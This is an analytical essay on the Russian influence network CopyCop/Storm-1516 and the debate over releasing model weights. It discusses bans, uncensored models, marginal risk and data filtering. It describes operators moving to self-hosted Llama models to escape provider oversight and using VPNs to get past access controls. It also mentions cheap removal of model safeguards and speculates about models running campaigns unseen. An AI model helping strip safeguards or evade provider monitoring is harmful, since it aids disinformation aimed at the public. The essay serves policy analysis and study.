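Storm-1516 remained active in 2026 and focused more on Europe. Early in the year, NewsGuard found that it was increasingly targeting France and Germany instead of the United States, and linked this to Europe's new role as Ukraine's main source of aid. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the campaign tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. According to DFRLab, its fabricated stories about Armenia reached millions of social media users. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes attempts to undermine trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves.

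Some of this activity doesn't need filler articles. In October 2026, a fake copy of the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk. Researchers tied the copy to Storm-1516, as Shandra (2026) recounts in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*. By imitating a real outlet, the operators can use its reputation instead of building one with months of rewritten news. If the campaign uses this tactic more, it will have less need for a model that writes articles around the clock.

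In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's computers. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and the exiled Russian outlet The Insider had examined the data beforehand. According to Hock, the data confirms that the CGE financed Dougan's work. It also contains proofs of payment for running the fake websites, regularly sent to Dougan in 2022 and 2023 by the man the Post identified as a GRU officer. This evidence makes Dougan's denials about money much harder to believe. CORRECTIV checked samples of the data against other information where it could, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the data.

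The messages also show that Dougan's position had worsened. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, describes him as largely forgotten and broke by 2026, and still trying to sell his services to security officials who had tired of him. In March he complained to friends that Russia's internet restrictions would "shut us off completely" if they continued. Moving his AI to Russia had protected him from Western companies, but he still depended on the Russian state to stay connected to his intended audience. The wider campaign kept going while he fell out with his backers, which suggests it didn't depend heavily on him.

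*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) calls the program Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI the heart of the campaign. The hacked data includes a simulation of this program, whose settings might identify the models. Server logs, if the hackers obtained any, could show how many articles the network produced before and after the summer of 2024.

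## What the case shows about releasing model weights

Those who worry about open-weight release and those who defend it can both cite CopyCop. The network very likely moved to a model that no AI company could switch off. But it had already published thousands of slanted articles a week using OpenAI's models, and nobody has shown that the move brought it more readers.

### The arguments on each side

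The case against open release starts from what a developer gives up. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues are mostly sympathetic to openness, but they acknowledge in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, doesn't normally see what people do with them, and can't stop users from training away the safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued from similar premises in 2023 that developers shouldn't openly release some highly capable future models, at least not at first.

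According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after their release.

CopyCop is a good example of the oversight lost when a company releases model weights. It runs the models on its own server, so no AI company can ban it or give investigators a record of its requests.

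Defenders of open release reply that the relevant harm is the marginal risk, which is what open models add to the risk from closed models or older technology. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. The study on disinformation included no evidence of marginal risk and no analysis of existing defences. These gaps don't make the study wrong, as they point out, but it can't show on its own that open models have made disinformation worse.

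Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their method doesn't always favour open release. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk. It has six steps, which give roughly these answers for CopyCop:

| Step | CopyCop |
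|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A state-backed network rewrites news to make fake newspapers look real |
| Assess the risk without open models | Already substantial, since the network first copied articles and then used OpenAI's models |
| Assess existing defences | AI companies ban accounts, web hosts remove sites and researchers expose them |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | The network secured its supply of text, but nobody has shown a gain in quality or audience |
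| Ask how easily others can defend against it | Web hosts and researchers can still act against the sites, but AI companies can't act against the server |
| State the uncertainties | Which model the network ran, and why it lost access in 2024 |

The answer also depends on whether one is judging open models as a whole or a single release. If there were no open models, CopyCop would have had to keep finding new ways to access closed ones, but if only Llama 3 had been unavailable, it could have used Mistral 7B, which had been public since September 2023 and may have been part of the operation anyway. NTIA counts only the risk that a new release adds beyond that of models already available, and by that test Llama 3 8B added very little to this operation.

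Critics can object that such a test lets every release through once the first one is out. NTIA anticipated this objection and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. After receiving 332 public comments, it concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions or rule them out for the future, and recommended monitoring. Its conclusions don't formally cover the models that Insikt Group named, because the executive order behind the report excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA called this a limitation, since small models can perform as well as older, larger ones.

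The benefits of open weights come partly from the same features that helped CopyCop. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records away from an AI company, just as Dougan could keep his instructions away from one. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights spread decisions about acceptable model behaviour among more people, increase competition and make research easier to repeat. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, but anyone can still download Dolphin and compare its output with CopyCop's articles.

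Meta's position has shifted. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called open-source AI the safer path. He argued that closing American models would do little to stop rival states, because those states are good at stealing models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns that much more capable AI would raise.

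### Do bans stop an operation or only move it?

CopyCop may have been banned from the AI service it used before, and if so, the ban seems to have prompted its move to self-hosted Llama 3 models. The network needed a few months and some of the GRU's money to replace the service it had lost.

Operations also move between closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, and links it to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. The ban hadn't stopped the actor, but Anthropic could also see its activity, and the two companies' findings together revealed the connection. When an operator moves to a model on a private server instead, no second company can see its activity there.

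A ban on AI accounts does not necessarily end the wider operation either. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported banning four clusters of accounts linked to Doppelganger, another Russian network, which had used OpenAI's models for translations and website copy much as CopyCop did. Sixteen months later, Insikt Group still listed Doppelganger among the networks likely to interfere in elections.

The most informative comparison is with a Russian and an Iranian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, after banning their ChatGPT accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact at 5 and the Iranian one's at 4 on a six-point scale, and that few of its earlier cases had risen above 1 or 2. If this is the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI has used before,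 the Russian operation reached as high a category as CopyCop's most successful story.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In one fake audio clip, an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets.

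Both groups got past a basic control. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs to disguise their location. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian group's articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI's controls evidently didn't prevent a long and fairly successful campaign.

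The Russian operators' ChatGPT accounts provided unusually good evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make campaign material. Losing their accounts may therefore have disrupted little beyond their internal reporting. But the reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the operators probably controlled the think tank rather than just watching it. Its local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

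It took a European intelligence service and a group of hackers to obtain this kind of evidence about Dougan. When an operation hosts its own model, the public probably loses more from providers' inability to see and expose it than from their inability to ban it, at least if a government funds the operator. For a poorer operator, buying and maintaining a server might be enough of an obstacle to make bans effective.

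OpenAI can catch only the operations that use ChatGPT, so its reports can't show how many have switched to running models on their own machines, or whether most operations use closed models. A propagandist who switched to a downloaded model and removed the model's stray remarks from the text might not appear in anyone's count.

The company that CopyCop relied on in early 2024 could do the most to settle this, because its records would show whether and when it banned the network's accounts and how many requests they had been sending. Researchers could then check archived copies of the sites to see whether output fell and how quickly it recovered. Figures from several AI companies on how often banned operations return would help show whether CopyCop is typical.

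### Could a release policy have prevented this?

CopyCop's use of Llama 3 already violated Meta's licence, whose acceptable use policy bars people from using the model to create or promote disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues observe that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. CopyCop is a covert network reportedly funded by the GRU, so it has little reason to fear the consequences of breaching a licence.

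Other users ignore licences too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 52 web applications that run on uncensored models and offer services such as erotic role-play, hacking help and malicious code. At least 25.5% of the open models behind these applications were used in ways that broke their licences.

Withholding Llama 3's weights would have made it harder for CopyCop to use Llama 3, but CopyCop could have used another model unless other developers had withheld theirs too. Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another, so no single website could have withdrawn it. Limiting release to approved researchers isn't secure either. Meta tried this with the first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon spread to other people.

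A narrower option is to leave the original weights public and remove the uncensored versions from sites such as Hugging Face. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on these models only when users report them. They identified 11,598 uncensored models there, and all 84 they checked at random were uncensored. A third of the models had also spread to at least one of five other platforms, so removing them only from Hugging Face would leave many copies online.

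That count includes more than deliberately altered models. The most popular entry, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral's base model, which never had safeguards to remove. A rule covering everything on the list would also apply to this standard starting point for legitimate work.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking.

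This approach is even less likely to prevent a model from being used to rewrite news with a slant. Writing a working cyberattack takes specialised knowledge, and a developer can identify at least some of the texts that teach it. Rewriting an article takes reading comprehension, paraphrase, control of tone and often translation. A model learns these skills from almost all of its training text, and needs them to shorten a report or soften an angry email. The training text doesn't have to include propaganda, because the slant comes from the operators' instructions. Removing enough text to prevent the misuse would leave the model bad at writing.

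Training Llama 3 to refuse requests for a political slant wouldn't help much, since others could remove those refusals too. CopyCop may not even have needed an uncensored version, because Meta's unaltered Llama 3 might have added the slant as readily as OpenAI's models had.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the ten instructions from the leaked French checklist to Meta's original model, the uncensored versions and models with filtered training data. If the original model complied, CopyCop gained little from using the uncensored versions. If a filtered model refused or failed, researchers could measure how much ordinary editing ability it had lost and whether a little fine-tuning restored the missing skill. Without such a result, there is little reason to think that any policy short of keeping all capable language models closed would have prevented this use.

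Insikt Group doesn't propose restricting weights. Three of its six recommendations are ways to use Recorded Future's own products. In the other three, it advises governments to use its findings to protect elections, news organisations to watch for networks that plagiarise their work, and AI providers to track misuse of their products. Insikt Group also wants governments, industry and civil society to keep exposing the network's stories, and search and AI companies to stop their systems from indexing and amplifying those stories.

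Insikt Group's advice to track misuse doesn't apply to self-hosted models, which it had just described CopyCop using. Its other proposals apply whatever model CopyCop uses, because they concern the sites and the spread of their stories. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, discussed the company's 2024 cases in a story on LAist. He said that AI helps such operations produce and translate more text but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting credible distribution.

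### Does the case apply to stronger models?

Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, which makes it about 375 times as large as either model Insikt Group named. A larger model would probably make fewer embarrassing mistakes when rewriting news, but it could hardly help CopyCop much, because the smaller model already produced more filler than anyone read.

Larger models are also harder to hide. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common level of compression, the weights need this much memory:

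- 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card
- 3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes, or 19 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each.

The GRU could afford a machine able to run a large model, but the machine would be impractical in a rented apartment. NTIA expects large models to run more often in commercial data centres, where someone other than the user could act on a complaint by shutting them down. Many groups that could set up a small server like CopyCop's would have to rent computing power to run a large model.

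The marginal risk could be much higher for tasks that few people can do well. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, and knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this with open models. That judgement now looks dated. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of an investigation into Chinese open-weight models. According to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), an American developer had found that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was about as skilled as an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

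The chairs put the cost of stripping the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with an open-source tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Open release may give such attackers help that closed models would refuse, whereas OpenAI's models had readily written CopyCop's slanted articles. Closed models might also refuse to produce much of what Lin and colleagues found, such as malicious code and sexual material involving children. They didn't look for propaganda, so their study can't show how common it is among users of uncensored models.

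Even so, the chairs don't want to end open release. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that their first recommendation is to build an American alternative that companies can download and adapt. The dispute is more about whose weights Americans download than about whether anyone should release them, and much of the chairs' concern is about dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months, and Airbnb uses customised Chinese models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs them on servers in the United States, which the committees say greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

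Stronger open models could still change influence operations if they took over distribution. The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish articles and prepare pitches to editors, but people ran the campaign and OpenAI eventually noticed it. A downloaded model that could find outlets, correspond with editors for months and maintain convincing personas would offer much more than the model that wrote CopyCop's articles, and no provider would be watching. The CopyCop case provides no evidence about how well a model would do this.

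A controlled trial could provide some evidence of what a leading open model adds to an influence operation. Researchers could ask teams to place harmless test articles with outlets that had agreed to take part, giving some teams a small open model, some a leading open model and some a closed model with its normal safeguards. If the leading open model allowed a few people to do the work of many, or to do things the closed model blocked, then CopyCop's experience with Llama 3 would be a poor guide to what such a model adds. For hacking, useful evidence would come from investigations of real attacks that identify the model used and establish whether the attackers could have managed without it.
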